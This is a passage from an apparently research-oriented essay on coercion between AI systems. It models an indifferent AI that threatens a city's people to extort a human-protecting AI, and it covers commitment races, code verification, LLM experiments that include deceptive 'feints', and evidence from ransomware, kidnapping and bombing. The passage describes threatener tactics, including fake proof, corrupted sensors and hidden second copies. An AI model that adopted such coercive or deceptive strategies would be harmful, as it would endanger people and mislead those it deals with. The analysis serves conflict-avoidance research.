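Better prediction doesn't clearly favour either side. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* leaves open whether visible code helps the threatener or the target, and reports an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor benefits. Suppose the human-protecting AI can read the indifferent AI's code but keeps its own hidden. The indifferent AI can bind itself to harm the city if its demand is refused, knowing that the human-protecting AI will see this. The human-protecting AI could bind itself to refuse, but the indifferent AI wouldn't see that and so wouldn't be deterred. If only the human-protecting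 AI's code were readable, it would have the advantage, so it might gain more from publishing its own code than from learning to read its rival's.

### The race to commit first

If the first visible commitment wins, both sides have a reason to commit quickly. The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) predicts an arms race in commitments among AI assistants, because an assistant that can bind itself more credibly is more likely to get its way. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) studies irrevocable commitments that can depend on other agents' commitments. In its example, a long conflict with many moves is reduced to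 a single phase in which the parties commit, after which they have no decisions left to make.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives the best-known form of the argument that agents will want to commit before their rivals do. It describes agents that care only about consequences as "bullies", because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. Which agent counts as first depends on what each has learned and when, not simply on which one acted earlier. An agent that avoids learning about its rival's commitment may be able to act as if the rival had not yet made one.

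Based on the city figures, the two sides would face very different risks in such a race. Suppose each must decide whether to bind itself without knowing whether the other has done so.

- The threatener gains 10 if the target is still free to comply and loses 1 if it isn't. It should commit unless it puts the chance that the target has already bound itself to refuse above 91%.
- The target saves 10 by binding itself to refuse if the threatener is still free, but suffers a loss of 10,000 instead of 10 if it isn't. It should commit only if it puts the chance that the threatener has already bound itself below 0.1%.

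If retaliation would raise the execution cost to 201, the threatener should be more cautious, committing blindly only when it sees less than a 5% chance that the target is already bound. The target's threshold stays at 0.1%. A human-protecting AI would therefore be reckless to commit blindly once a rival might have committed. It could bind itself more safely before any dangerous rival existed, but it would then have to decide what counts as a threat while knowing very little about future opponents.

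Kokotajlo worries about commitments of this kind. He imagines two AI systems that each commit early to punishing bullying severely. One treats a demand as unfair if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains, and the other uses a rival formula. They meet many years later and fight an all-out war, although each made its commitment only to discourage bullying.

*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even very capable systems might not foresee the danger of racing to commit, because the pressure to commit early is also pressure to commit before thinking it through. Brutal threats are rare among people today, but the paper answers that an AI could make devastating commitments simply by altering its code, and that it might not expect to meet other powerful agents who would punish or exploit it. The point about code doesn't fit present systems, because nobody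 can reliably find their goals in their code, let alone edit them. Kokotajlo, who wrote the paper, isn't certain the problem is a big one. His argument is theoretical, and it assumes agents that can bind themselves well but can't agree to wait.

An AI could reduce the danger by making a more careful commitment. In the Effective Altruism Foundation's version, each agent commits to carry out its threat only if the other rejects a particular split of the prize, which both calculate with the same bargaining formula. If both would get more from this split than they expect from a contest of threats, both have reason to make this commitment, and neither carries out its threat. According to the agenda itself, this approach is brittle. It fails if the agents use different formulas, as in Kokotajlo's war, or estimate each other's payoffs slightly differently.

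### How the target could know that the code is real

In a program game, the program that a player shows is by definition the program that acts, but real AI systems come with no such guarantee. Clifton has suggested that AI systems could prove their intentions by letting rivals inspect copies of them, but a rival would need a way to tell a true copy from a fake. Very little research on program games addresses this problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) assumes that players can read each other's code precisely and leaves weaker assumptions to future work.

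The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda illustrates the gap with two robots that play a game by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but unless something ensures that the program moves the robot's finger, the robot may press a different button. For the city, the target would need to know that the code it read was running, that this code controlled the means of attack, and that no other copy could overrule it. (Whether the attack could really hurt anyone is a separate matter.)

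A threatener needs weaker proof than a target that wants to show it will always refuse. The target in the city example needs to see only a 0.1% chance of harm to comply, so code that it considers 99% likely to be fake could still be enough. The threatener gains on average if it sees more than a one in eleven chance of compliance, so the target must make it about 91% sure of a refusal. With retaliation, the threatener would need to be only a little under 5% sure of a refusal to be deterred. Poor verification therefore favours the threatener unless somebody is likely to retaliate.

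**Jointly built hardware.** Two AI systems could build a computer together, inspect every part and use it to run the program that carries out the commitment. This might work for a peace treaty, which both sides want to succeed, but it works badly for a threat, because the target would be helping to build the machine that threatens its own city and would have a strong reason to sabotage it. A neutral third party could run the machine instead, but it would then be taking part in the extortion, and both sides would have to trust it. In either case, the threatener could keep another copy of itself elsewhere with the power to call off the attack.

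Hardware attestation lets a distant party check which software a machine is running without having to trust the machine's owner. Some chips can compute a cryptographic hash of the software loaded on them and sign it with a secret built-in key, and the distant party then checks the signature. That party must still trust the chip's manufacturer and rely on the owner being unable to extract the key or tamper with the chip. An AI making threats would probably have physical control of its own hardware and much to gain by tampering. Even a genuine signature covers only one machine at one moment. It provides no information about offline copies or about how the software will behave if its demand is refused.

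**Behavioural tests.** The target could question the threatener or run a copy of it through many simulated refusals. If the copy carried out the threat in all of 300 independent trials, the target could be about 95% confident that the copy would back down in less than 1% of such trials. A real refusal might turn out differently. For example, a copy that recognised the simulation could act as if it were bound, even if the threatener would back down when the losses were real. The target can test the actual decision only by refusing, which is too late to help it decide whether to refuse. Duclaux and colleagues cite models that outsiders can query but not look inside as an example of *partial transparency*, in which one program has only probabilities for what the other program is. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They did not study threats,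 where more transparency could help either side.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. In principle, their methods could reveal whether an AI has really acquired a desire for revenge, which attestation can't. But proofs about the programs in the theory, which are a few lines long, can't simply be applied to a large model, which consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

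These methods could be stronger together. For example, attestation might show that a particular model is running, and interpretability might show what that model would do. Nobody would then have to trust the threatener's own account, but there could still be a hidden second copy.

### What happens when language models play such games

Before language models, programs that tried to read each other's code did badly. According to Glass, they did so poorly in an open tournament in 2013 that the top three places went to programs that ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

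Language models do much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments removed and revealing class names replaced, and 84% of the time with nearly every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance, which matters here because a threatener may deliberately leave the harm to chance. Models have improved a good deal since then, so current ones would probably score higher.

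An error rate of 12 to 16% would matter more in a threat than in this test. If a target mistook one committed threatener in eight for a bluffer, it would lose the city each time it acted on the mistake. Because that loss would be so large, it should comply even when the code looks harmless.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten rounds of programming, and before each new round the agents could study the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to use deception where it helped. Only the deceptive agents frequently used feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead the opponent, and the feints gave them little advantage. Programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards,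 when agents relied more on what they had seen their opponents do. This may be sensible in a repeated game, but a threat against a city might come only once, with no history to learn from.

Glass replaced the programs with short written strategies. In each round one player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally with the other or keeps it all. A language model reads both strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. The winner among nine strategies shared with exactly those players that would share with it. Always sharing came second to last, and never sharing came last.

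One pairing in the tournament resembles Kokotajlo's war on a small scale. A strategy called Cooperation coalition refuses to share with anyone who is generous to exploiters. Another, Chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Both are meant to protect cooperation, but Cooperation coalition punishes players who always share, and Chivalry punishes anyone who punishes those players. When the two met, each kept everything for itself. Each had interpreted the other's strategy correctly, so clearer code wouldn't have helped.

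Both experiments guarantee that the submitted text determines the action, so they leave out the true-copy problem. They also involve only points and small sums, and there is no third party to threaten. They are evidence that current models can interpret and respond to each other's commitments, but only weak evidence of how the models would use that ability in a serious conflict.

### Softening a clash between commitments

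If two AI systems bind themselves to incompatible demands, they may still avoid the worst outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, each player in a program game has its own reason to add a clause that makes such a conflict less harmful.

Their example is a meeting that two AI assistants must schedule. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and a third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, nobody meets and both get 0. Suppose each side expects the other to yield and submits a program that insists on its own favourite. They could add a *renegotiation* clause that works in three steps:

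1. Check whether the other program has a renegotiation clause too.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both followed their original instructions.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both clauses name the same improvement, such as the third slot, switch to it. Otherwise, follow the original instructions.

The clause takes effect only when both sides have it and both do at least as well by using it. Otherwise the program acts as it would without the clause. A player therefore loses nothing by adding the clause, provided the other program doesn't treat the player worse for it.

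The players might still name different improvements and clash again. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program, and have both programs pick an outcome that appears in both sets. They prove that players will then be willing to guarantee each other at least the payoff each gets in the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if it can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. In the scheduling game, the guaranteed minimum is 1 for each player.

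In the city example, the efficient outcomes range from no concession, worth 0 to both sides, to full compliance, worth +10 to the threatener and −10 to the target. The guarantee is therefore 0 for the threatener and −10 for the target. If one program would harm the city after a refusal and the other always refuses, the clauses replace the harm with an outcome that gives each side at least its guaranteed amount. In the least favourable case, the city survives but the target might have to switch off the disputed chips, losing 10 while the threatener gains nothing.

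The proof needs several assumptions besides readable code:

- Both sides know each other's payoffs.
- They submit their programs at the same time, and neither treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose.
- Each is certain that the other won't punish it for adding the clause or for offering the guaranteed minimum.
- If a larger set of acceptable outcomes is no worse for a player, it chooses the larger set.
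- The rule for picking among shared outcomes never makes anyone worse off when the programs add options that everyone likes at least as much.

The authors considered the assumption about punishment mild, since a player would seem to gain nothing by punishing an offer that leaves it no worse off. Lukas Finnveden has since pointed out that a player might gain by offering less to an opponent known to accept the minimum. The authors accept that their argument is questionable as it stands and have sketched a repair, in which a program offers the minimum only to opponents that don't exploit the offer. They aren't yet confident that the repair works.

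The guarantee can also protect the target very little. In the earlier example, the target values all its machines at 1,000. If the threatener could demand all of them, handing them over would also be an efficient outcome, so the target could be sure only of losing no more than 1,000. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents with certain beliefs may end up barely above the minimum even after many rounds of renegotiation.

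The result also doesn't cover how softer failures affect the number of threats. A threatener that meets a firm refusal loses 1, or 201 if others retaliate, but it loses nothing if the target has the clause, so a threat becomes worth making however small its chance of success. In the model, the clause can't encourage the threatener because both sides choose their programs at the same time. A real threatener might study its target for months before deciding whether to threaten it, and DiGiovanni and colleagues list games like this, where one side moves first, as an open question.

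## How the target could check the danger and the promise of safety

The target has to check whether the threatener could carry out the harm, as well as whether it would. An AI that has irrevocably committed itself to harming a city is no danger to that city if it can't reach it. Suppose the target estimates a 50% chance that the threatener has the means, a 50% chance that the people are within its reach, and a 40% chance that it would then follow through. If these chances are independent, the probability that refusing leads to harm is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%. In the earlier example, where the target values the people at 1,000 and would lose 50 by complying, it should comply if this probability is above 5%. Evidence that halved any one of the estimates would lower the probability to exactly that threshold.

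The best evidence on how such checks work comes from kidnapping and ransomware, and it applies to AI systems only by analogy.

### Whether the threatener has the means

The obvious way to prove an ability is to use it, but using it can destroy it. If an AI has secret access to systems that a city depends on and proves this by switching one of them off, the target learns where the weakness is and can warn the owners. Unlike a large force in plain view, secret access loses much of its power once it is revealed.

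Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the people are certainly within reach, but the target sees only a 5% chance that the threatener has the means to harm them and a 40% chance that it would use those means. The chance of harm is 2%, so the target refuses. A demonstration then removes all doubt about the means but also prompts the target to improve its defences. If an attack would still have a 25% chance of working, the chance of harm is 10% and the target should comply. If the new defences reduce the attack's chance of working to 10%, the chance of harm is 4%. The target refuses again, and the threatener has lost most of its capability without gaining compliance.

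A threatener with a fragile capability will want to show as little of it as possible, but a bluffer can also claim fragility as an excuse for showing nothing.

Cryptography might help a little. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests that physical versions of such proofs might help close the gap between what a program decides and what a machine does. A similar proof might let a threatener show that it can enter a system without revealing how. The target would still learn which system to disconnect, unless the proof covered a long list of systems and hid which one the threatener could enter.

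Ransomware victims face a simpler version of this problem. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and many attackers now also steal data and threaten to publish it. Voce and Morgan (2026) interviewed 33 Australian victims for *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*, a study for the government's criminology institute. Some of the ransom messages quoted the recipient's password as proof of a break-in. One recipient recognised a password from 2003, found nothing wrong with the computer, changed the password and deleted the messages. Victims took a threat seriously mainly when they found real damage, such as files they could no longer open. Knowing a password was weak evidence that the attackers could do harm, because they could have got it from somebody else's data breach.

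### Partial execution

A threatener can provide stronger evidence by carrying out part of the threat, which in this case means harming some people. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists this among the ways to show commitment, but notes that it doesn't work for threats that the threatener could carry out only in the distant future, after the conflict is over.

Suppose the indifferent AI harms a tenth of the city. The target can't undo that loss and now has 900 left to lose instead of 1,000, so its threshold for complying rises only from 5% to 5.6%. Its estimate of the probability that the threatener can and will harm the rest would probably rise much more. A small demonstration therefore leaves the threatener with most of its leverage, whereas harming half the city would raise the threshold to 10%.

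Retaliation makes harming some victims first, as proof of ability, much less worthwhile. In the earlier example, the threatener lost 200 to retaliation if it harmed the city and gained 50 if its threat succeeded. If harming the first victims alone provokes three quarters of that retaliation, the threatener loses 150 to gain 50. Carrying out the rest of the threat would then bring only another 50 in retaliation, so the remaining threat is easier to believe, but a threatener that foresaw this wouldn't have started. Attacking an empty building might prove the same ability and provoke less retaliation. An indifferent AI has no reason of its own to prefer the empty building, so its choice depends on whether anyone would punish it for harming people.

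Some terrorist groups make such demonstrations with hostages who would have brought in no ransom, so they give up little by harming them. Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London who studies the ransom business, writes in Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016) that kidnappers often torture or kill hostages from countries that refuse to negotiate, to put pressure on governments that are still talking. Tom Keatinge, who studies terrorist finance, makes the same observation in King's College London's *Uncoordinated international ban on terrorist kidnap-for-ransom demands leaves citizens at greater risk* (2017). An AI that threatened several cities might likewise attack one whose protector had already refused to negotiate, to put pressure on the others.

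Giving in after a demonstration can encourage more violence. Shortland (2019), in *Held to ransom*, warns that if a family offers more money each time kidnappers threaten violence, the kidnappers will repeat the threats and escalate the violence until it stops working. Professional advisers therefore try to make sure that the family never improves its offer in response to a threat of violence. That advice is hard for a family to follow, and might be harder for an AI that counts every victim as a loss.

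### Whether the people are within reach and unharmed

The target has no reason to make concessions to protect people whom the threatener can't reach or who are already dead. Kidnap negotiators deal with both possibilities. In a *virtual kidnapping*, criminals demand a ransom for someone they have never held. In a real one, the hostage may have died or been sold to another group.

Humanitarian Outcomes' *Abduction, kidnapping and hostage situations* (2025), a guide for aid organisations, recommends asking to speak to the hostage and insisting on proof of life. The organisation asks a question whose answer only the hostage is likely to know. A correct answer shows that the hostage is still alive and that the caller can communicate with them, which an old photograph can't show. The guide also recommends that the organisation keep collecting new questions from the family so that it can check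 again, and agree a code word with the kidnappers so that impostors can't take over the negotiation. If no credible proof arrives, the guide suggests considering whether to stop negotiating.

Specialists make these checks more reliable. According to Shortland, insurers at Lloyd's of London give insured families and employers immediate access to experienced consultants, who find out whether the person demanding money holds a live hostage, advise on the negotiation and help arrange the payment. Shortland reports that about 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnappings return safely. Verification is only one part of this system, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the checks alone.

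Recordings have become much weaker evidence. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) warns that criminals alter photographs from social media and send them as proof that they hold someone. A close look may reveal a missing scar or tattoo, so some criminals send the photographs in messages that disappear before the family can examine them. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) describes a case where the fake evidence was a familiar voice.

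After Nancy Guthrie, the mother of an American television presenter, disappeared in early 2026, a senior FBI official said that investigators could no longer simply trust a video as proof of life. *Savannah Guthrie's demand for mom's 'proof of life' is complicated* (Ortutay and White, 2026) also reports that prosecutors charged a man who had followed the case on television with sending the family messages about bitcoin. According to PBS's *Tell us where to look for her*, the FBI dismissed some ransom notes as mere attempts at extortion while continuing to evaluate others. In October, a former FBI agent described further ransom emails containing an image that appeared to be AI-generated (IBTimes UK, *Nancy Guthrie Case Takes Disturbing Turn With an AI-Generated Image*, 2026).

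Easily made fakes also hurt threateners who are telling the truth. Suppose one claim in a hundred is real, and every real threatener can supply a convincing video, but so can 2% of impostors. A claim with a video then has about a one in three chance of being real. If half of the impostors learn to make such videos, the chance drops to 2%. If a real threatener would certainly follow through, a target with a 5% threshold should comply in the first case and refuse in the second. A real threatener might therefore look for proof that is harder to forge.

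A city is also much harder to check than a single hostage, because one correct answer shows only that one resident is alive. The target could question a random sample. If 60 residents all answered correctly, it could be about 95% confident that at least 95% of the population could still answer. But an AI that controlled the city's telephone network could choose who answers. If it had read the residents' messages, it might also know the answers and be able to imitate the residents in live conversation. To rule out imitation, the target would have to ask about things that nobody had ever written down or said near a microphone, and it would need to know the answers itself.

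The threatener could also corrupt the target's sources of information. If it has broken into cameras and hospital records, it could show healthy people in a city where many have died, or show its machines surrounding a city that they have never entered. Separate sources help only if one break-in can't corrupt them all. If three sensors each have an independent 10% chance of giving false readings, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand. But if all three send their readings through the same network, and the threatener has a 10% chance of controlling that network, three sensors give little better protection than one. A human-protecting AI would do better to combine its own satellites with people on the ground and messages that travel by another route.

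Such checks take time, which gives the threatener a reason to set a short deadline, such as before the next satellite passes over the city. Humanitarian Outcomes advises organisations to use a spokesperson who has no authority to make decisions and has to consult others first. An AI could do the same by letting a limited program handle the conversation, though a threatener might suspect the delay was deliberate.

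### Whether compliance would keep the people safe

The target's rule so far has assumed that complying prevents the harm. Without that assumption, let p be the chance of harm after a refusal and s the chance of harm after compliance. Refusing brings an expected loss of p × harm. Complying brings the loss of the demand plus s × harm. Complying is therefore better on average only if

(p − s) × harm > demand

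With a harm of 1,000 and a demand of 50, compliance has to reduce the danger by more than five percentage points:

| Chance of harm after a refusal | The target should comply only if the chance of harm after compliance is below |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | No value is low enough |
| 6% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 100% | 95% |

The less likely harm is after a refusal, the more reliable the promise of safety must be to justify complying. If the chance of harm after a refusal is 10%, compliance has to cut it by more than half. A target that is sure of harm after a refusal should comply even if the promise is poor. With a harm of 10,000 and a demand of 10, compliance only has to reduce the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point. Distrust therefore protects a human-protecting AI better from large demands than from small ones.

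Indifference to people makes the threatener's promise to spare them harder to believe. An AI that cared even slightly about them would have a reason of its own to spare them once it had what it wanted. An indifferent AI would spare them only as long as it would lose something by harming them, and even a small gain could change that. Suppose the chips it has just won make it worth expanding, and it would gain 2 by clearing the city for new buildings but lose 1 by harming the people. It would then break its promise. An AI that also valued the people at 5 would lose 6 by harming them, so it would keep the promise, but the same concern would raise its loss from carrying out the original threat from 1 to 6.

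An indifferent AI also has no reason of its own to prevent accidents. If it leaves an automatic attack mechanism switched on after the deal, a fault could harm the people it had agreed to spare.

Expected retaliation makes the threat harder to believe, but it makes the promise of safety more believable because an AI that would lose 200 by harming the city has a strong reason to leave it alone after the target complies. Without retaliation, the AI would lose almost nothing by carrying out the threat, but its promise would also be least believable. This weakens the view that indifference gives an AI strong leverage at little loss to itself.

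The threatener can also come back. A kidnapper who releases a hostage gives up the lever, but a city stays where it is. If the threatener repeats its demand after each payment with probability r, and the target always pays, the expected total is

demand / (1 − r)

If each demand is for 50 and has an even chance of being followed by another, the target can expect to pay 100 in total. Refusing has the same expected loss when the chance of harm is 10%, so the target gains nothing by complying, even if it is certain that the threatener will never harm people once the target has paid for their safety.

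The two sides could try to solve this by dividing the deal into steps. The target might hand over a tenth of the chips each time the threatener withdraws from a tenth of the city. At each step, the target would give up 5 and reduce its expected loss by 10. If the threatener broke its promise, the target would lose only one instalment. But the target would need to know that the threatener had withdrawn and couldn't return.

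One AI's promise to spare the city doesn't bind other AIs, which might make threats of their own. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers "threat auctions", in which several extortioners threaten a target that can't satisfy them all. Baumann tentatively thinks these wouldn't work well, because a target facing so many demands has more reason to refuse every one.

Kidnappers face the same distrust, because they usually deal with a family only once and a released hostage may become a witness. Shortland argues in *Kidnap* that such deals need a "shadow of the future", meaning that honest dealing today has to affect later business. About twenty underwriters at Lloyd's create one by sharing information, so a kidnapper who cheats or kills suffers for it in later negotiations. They also try to keep ransoms so low that kidnapping barely pays, because large profits attract more kidnappers.

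AI systems that protect people could share information in a similar way. However, this would influence only a threatener that planned to make more threats, and that kind of threatener also has the most reason to come back with another demand. An AI that needed only a single block of chips to win a conflict would have no reason to protect its reputation for later threats.

### What ransomware shows about promises

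Ransomware offers more evidence because attackers promise both to unlock files and to delete stolen data. A victim can test the key to the files, but can't check whether the attacker has deleted every copy of the data.

Attackers often fail to get paid. *Ransomware targeting individuals and small businesses* (Voce and Morgan, 2025) reports that 12.2% of 331 Australian victims surveyed in early 2023 had paid or tried to pay in the most recent attack. Among the small-business owners, the share was 22.6%. Larger organisations seem to pay more often. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis puts the share that paid in 2025 at 28%, its lowest on record, according to SC Media's *Ransomware incidence spike met with plummeting payment rates*. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives 48%, but only for victims whose data the attackers had encrypted.

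In Voce and Morgan's interviews, all but one of the 33 victims refused to pay, most of them because they distrusted the attackers. One attacker offered to unlock a single file as proof, much as a kidnapper might let a hostage answer a question. The victim still doubted that the attacker would unlock the rest, and stopped negotiating. The sample showed that the attacker could restore the files, but not that the attacker would. Many victims could also recover data from backups, so they had less to lose by refusing than an AI protecting people would.

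Figures on what happens after payment vary widely:

- An official Australian bulletin, *Ransomware victimisation among Australian computer users* (2021), cites a survey by the security company Mimecast in which 34% of companies that paid did not get their data back.
- Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* cites a 2025 survey in which only 10% of payers recovered more than 90% of their data, and 69% reported more than one attack.
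- A survey by Proofpoint, described in TechRadar's *Bad news — paying a ransomware demand might cause hackers to come back*, found that 56% paid once and regained access, 37% soon faced a second demand, and 2% paid and never regained access.

All three surveys come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and they measure different things, so none gives a reliable value for s. In all three, though, payment often failed to end the matter. Suppose the city faces a 37% chance of another demand after each payment and a 2% chance of harm even if it complies. At a price of 50 per demand, its expected payments are about 79, and complying reduces its expected loss from harm by 80. Complying looked clearly worthwhile when the city expected to pay only once, but it is now only slightly better than refusing.

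The evidence that paying a ransom attracts further attacks is weaker. In Voce and Morgan's survey, 51.7% of victims had received more than one ransom message within a year. Among these repeat victims, 40.5% of small-business owners had paid in a separate incident, compared with 10% of others. Criminals reportedly share lists of people who pay, but small businesses may also attract more attacks because they are visible and poorly defended.

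Promises to delete data have a particularly bad record. When police took down the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recalls that many professionals had recommended paying LockBit because it seemed to have a strong financial reason to keep its word. But nobody could see the copies, so LockBit could keep them without hurting its reputation. In June 2026, another group stole customer records from the software company Klue. After a ransom was reportedly paid to have the records deleted, a separate criminal group turned out to still have samples of the data and the victims' names.

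If an AI promised to spare a city and then harmed the people, everyone would notice, so its reputation might restrain it. But it might be able to break the promise unnoticed by keeping the means to threaten them again. The analogy with ransomware therefore gives more reason to expect repeated demands than to expect a massacre after the target gives in.

In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting it. But the average payment across all its cases rose to almost $1.9 million, while the median fell to $150,000. Coveware attributes the gap to a few very large payments over stolen data, driven partly by attacks on law firms with highly sensitive records. This fits the rule above, since a victim with enough to lose may pay even for a promise it can't check. An AI that protects humans might resemble those law firms more than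 the typical victim.

The target, like the threatener, has a reason to distort the evidence, because it may escape the demand by appearing unconvinced or unable to pay. One of the ransomware victims persuaded an attacker that he had no money, and the attacker restored his computer without payment.

| What the target must know | Evidence it could use | How the threatener could fake or spoil it | How the target could fake or spoil it |
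|---|---|---|---|
| The threatener has the means | A demonstration, real damage or a proof of access | Take credit for an accident, or present old stolen data as current access | Hide the damage, or secretly repair the weakness |
| The people are within reach | Its own satellites and sensors, and reports from people on the ground | Send false readings, or set a deadline too short for checking | Evacuate people secretly, or announce an evacuation that never happened |
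| The people are unharmed | Fresh questions to randomly chosen residents | Imitate residents, or control who can answer | Claim that the people are already dead, so that the threatener has nothing left to bargain with |
| Compliance would keep them safe | The threatener's record, what it would lose by doing harm, and a withdrawal in steps | Keep small promises to build trust before breaking a large one | Hand over sabotaged chips, which would give the threatener a reason to break its promise |
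| The threatener won't repeat the demand | Joint inspection as the threatener destroys its means of attack | Hide a second set, or pass it to an ally | Pretend to have nothing left to give |

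## Whether harming people wins more than attacking resources

There is no known case of one AI system threatening real people to coerce another, so the evidence on what such a threat might win comes from human bombing campaigns, terrorist groups and hostage-takers. In these conflicts, hurting civilians has seldom won large concessions. It seems to work better when the demand is small, and it has worked in a few cases where the threatened harm was overwhelming. The threat against the city may be most like those few cases.

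### Bombing civilians and bombing armies

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape tested the common belief that air power forces governments to give in by hurting their people. He collected 33 air campaigns from 1917 to 1991 in which one side tried to make another give up something important. He split some of them where conditions changed midway, which gave 40 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target met the demands before its final defeat, because after total defeat the attacker has already fought the whole war that coercion was supposed to avoid.

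Pape rated each target's civilian vulnerability, which measures punishment, and its military vulnerability, which measures denial. Civilian vulnerability is high if at least 1% of the population might die despite the best precautions, and very high at 5%. Military vulnerability is high if the target can't be sure of holding the disputed territory even with extra military effort. The table combines "high" with "very high".

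| | High military vulnerability | Low or medium military vulnerability | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High civilian vulnerability** | 6 successes in 8 cases | 2 in 8 | 8 in 16 (50%) |
| **Low or medium civilian vulnerability** | 8 in 9 | 0 in 15 | 8 in 24 (33%) |
| **All cases** | 14 in 17 (82%) | 2 in 23 (9%) | 16 in 40 (40%) |

Whether attackers succeeded depended heavily on the target's military vulnerability and only slightly on the danger to its civilians. That slight effect came from four cases involving nuclear weapons. In the remaining cases, attackers succeeded a third of the time whether the danger to civilians was great or slight, and they failed in all 21 cases where the target's military position was reasonably sound.

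American bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed to make North Vietnam end the insurgency in the South. A similar campaign in 1972 killed fewer civilians but helped persuade the North to negotiate. Pape explains in a later article, *Hammer and Anvil*, that by 1972 the North had switched from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, which bombing could stop.

Pape's theory comes down to a formula for the value of resisting:

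R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

The value of resisting is R = B × p(B) − C × p(C), where B is what the target could keep by resisting, p(B) is its chance of keeping it, C is the harm it would suffer by resisting, and p(C) is the chance of that harm. The target should concede when R is negative. For example, a state might have an 80% chance of holding a territory worth 100, but be certain to suffer civilian losses it counts as 50 if it resists. R is 80 − 50 = 30, so the state keeps fighting. If the attacker destroys enough of the state's army to cut its chance to 20%, R falls to −30 and the state should concede, even though the danger to civilians hasn't changed.

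Punishment can also work in this formula if C is large enough. If the state counted the civilian losses as 500 instead of 50, R would be −420 even with its army intact. If resistance is certain to keep the prize, the formula reduces to the earlier rule that a target should comply when the expected harm exceeds the demand. Pape's theory therefore allows threats against people to succeed, but his cases suggest that governments at war rarely count civilian losses heavily enough for conventional bombing to work.

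Pape argues that nuclear threats are different because they put so many people at risk that civilian vulnerability decides the outcome. All four nuclear attempts in his sample succeeded, but in two of them, Japan in August 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1962, the target was also militarily vulnerable. That leaves only Korea in 1953 and Suez in 1956 to separate the effect of civilian vulnerability from that of military vulnerability. Two cases are very little evidence, especially since attackers often applied other kinds of pressure at the same time.

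Pape's choice of cases limits what we can learn from them about AI systems. He left out small demands because a target might meet them under very little pressure. For example, he excluded Britain's 1934 bombing of Quteibi tribesmen in Aden, which was meant to collect a $500 fine and make them hand over some criminals. That makes sense in a book about war, but an AI that demands computing capacity worth 10 by threatening harm that its target counts as a loss of 10,000 is also making a small demand relative to the harm.

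A second weakness is that Pape rated the targets himself, knowing how each dispute had ended. Rating a state's military vulnerability also comes close to predicting the result, since a state that can't hold a territory will probably lose it whether it concedes or fights.

A reply in War on the Rocks accepts that bombing is unlikely to turn civilians against their government, but argues that strategic air power can be highly effective in all but the shortest wars because it makes decision-makers feel the war's losses. Pape thinks that even successful coercion usually saves an attacker little time or expense compared with fighting on to defeat the enemy. If that also held for AI systems, a threatener would have less reason to expect an easy victory.

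*When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (Horowitz and Reiter, 2001) used a statistical model to separate the possible influences on the success of every attempt at coercion with air power from 1917 to 1999. It found that success was more likely when the target's military was more vulnerable, but that the vulnerability of its civilians had no effect. Attackers did worse when they demanded a change of leadership. According to figures quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013), 19 of the 53 attempts (36%) succeeded.

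This is only partly independent support for Pape, because the two studies cover mostly the same period and therefore many of the same campaigns. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate effect. If half of the 53 targets had high civilian vulnerability, the success rates of the two halves would have to differ by about 26 percentage points before a simple test could distinguish the gap from chance.

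Horowitz and Reiter also found that the target's type of government made no difference to whether it gave in. This is only weak evidence that caring more about civilians doesn't make a government easier to coerce. Democratic leaders answer to voters, but democracy is a poor measure of how much a government values each life, and every government in the sample was also pursuing other aims.

### What terrorists and hostage-takers win

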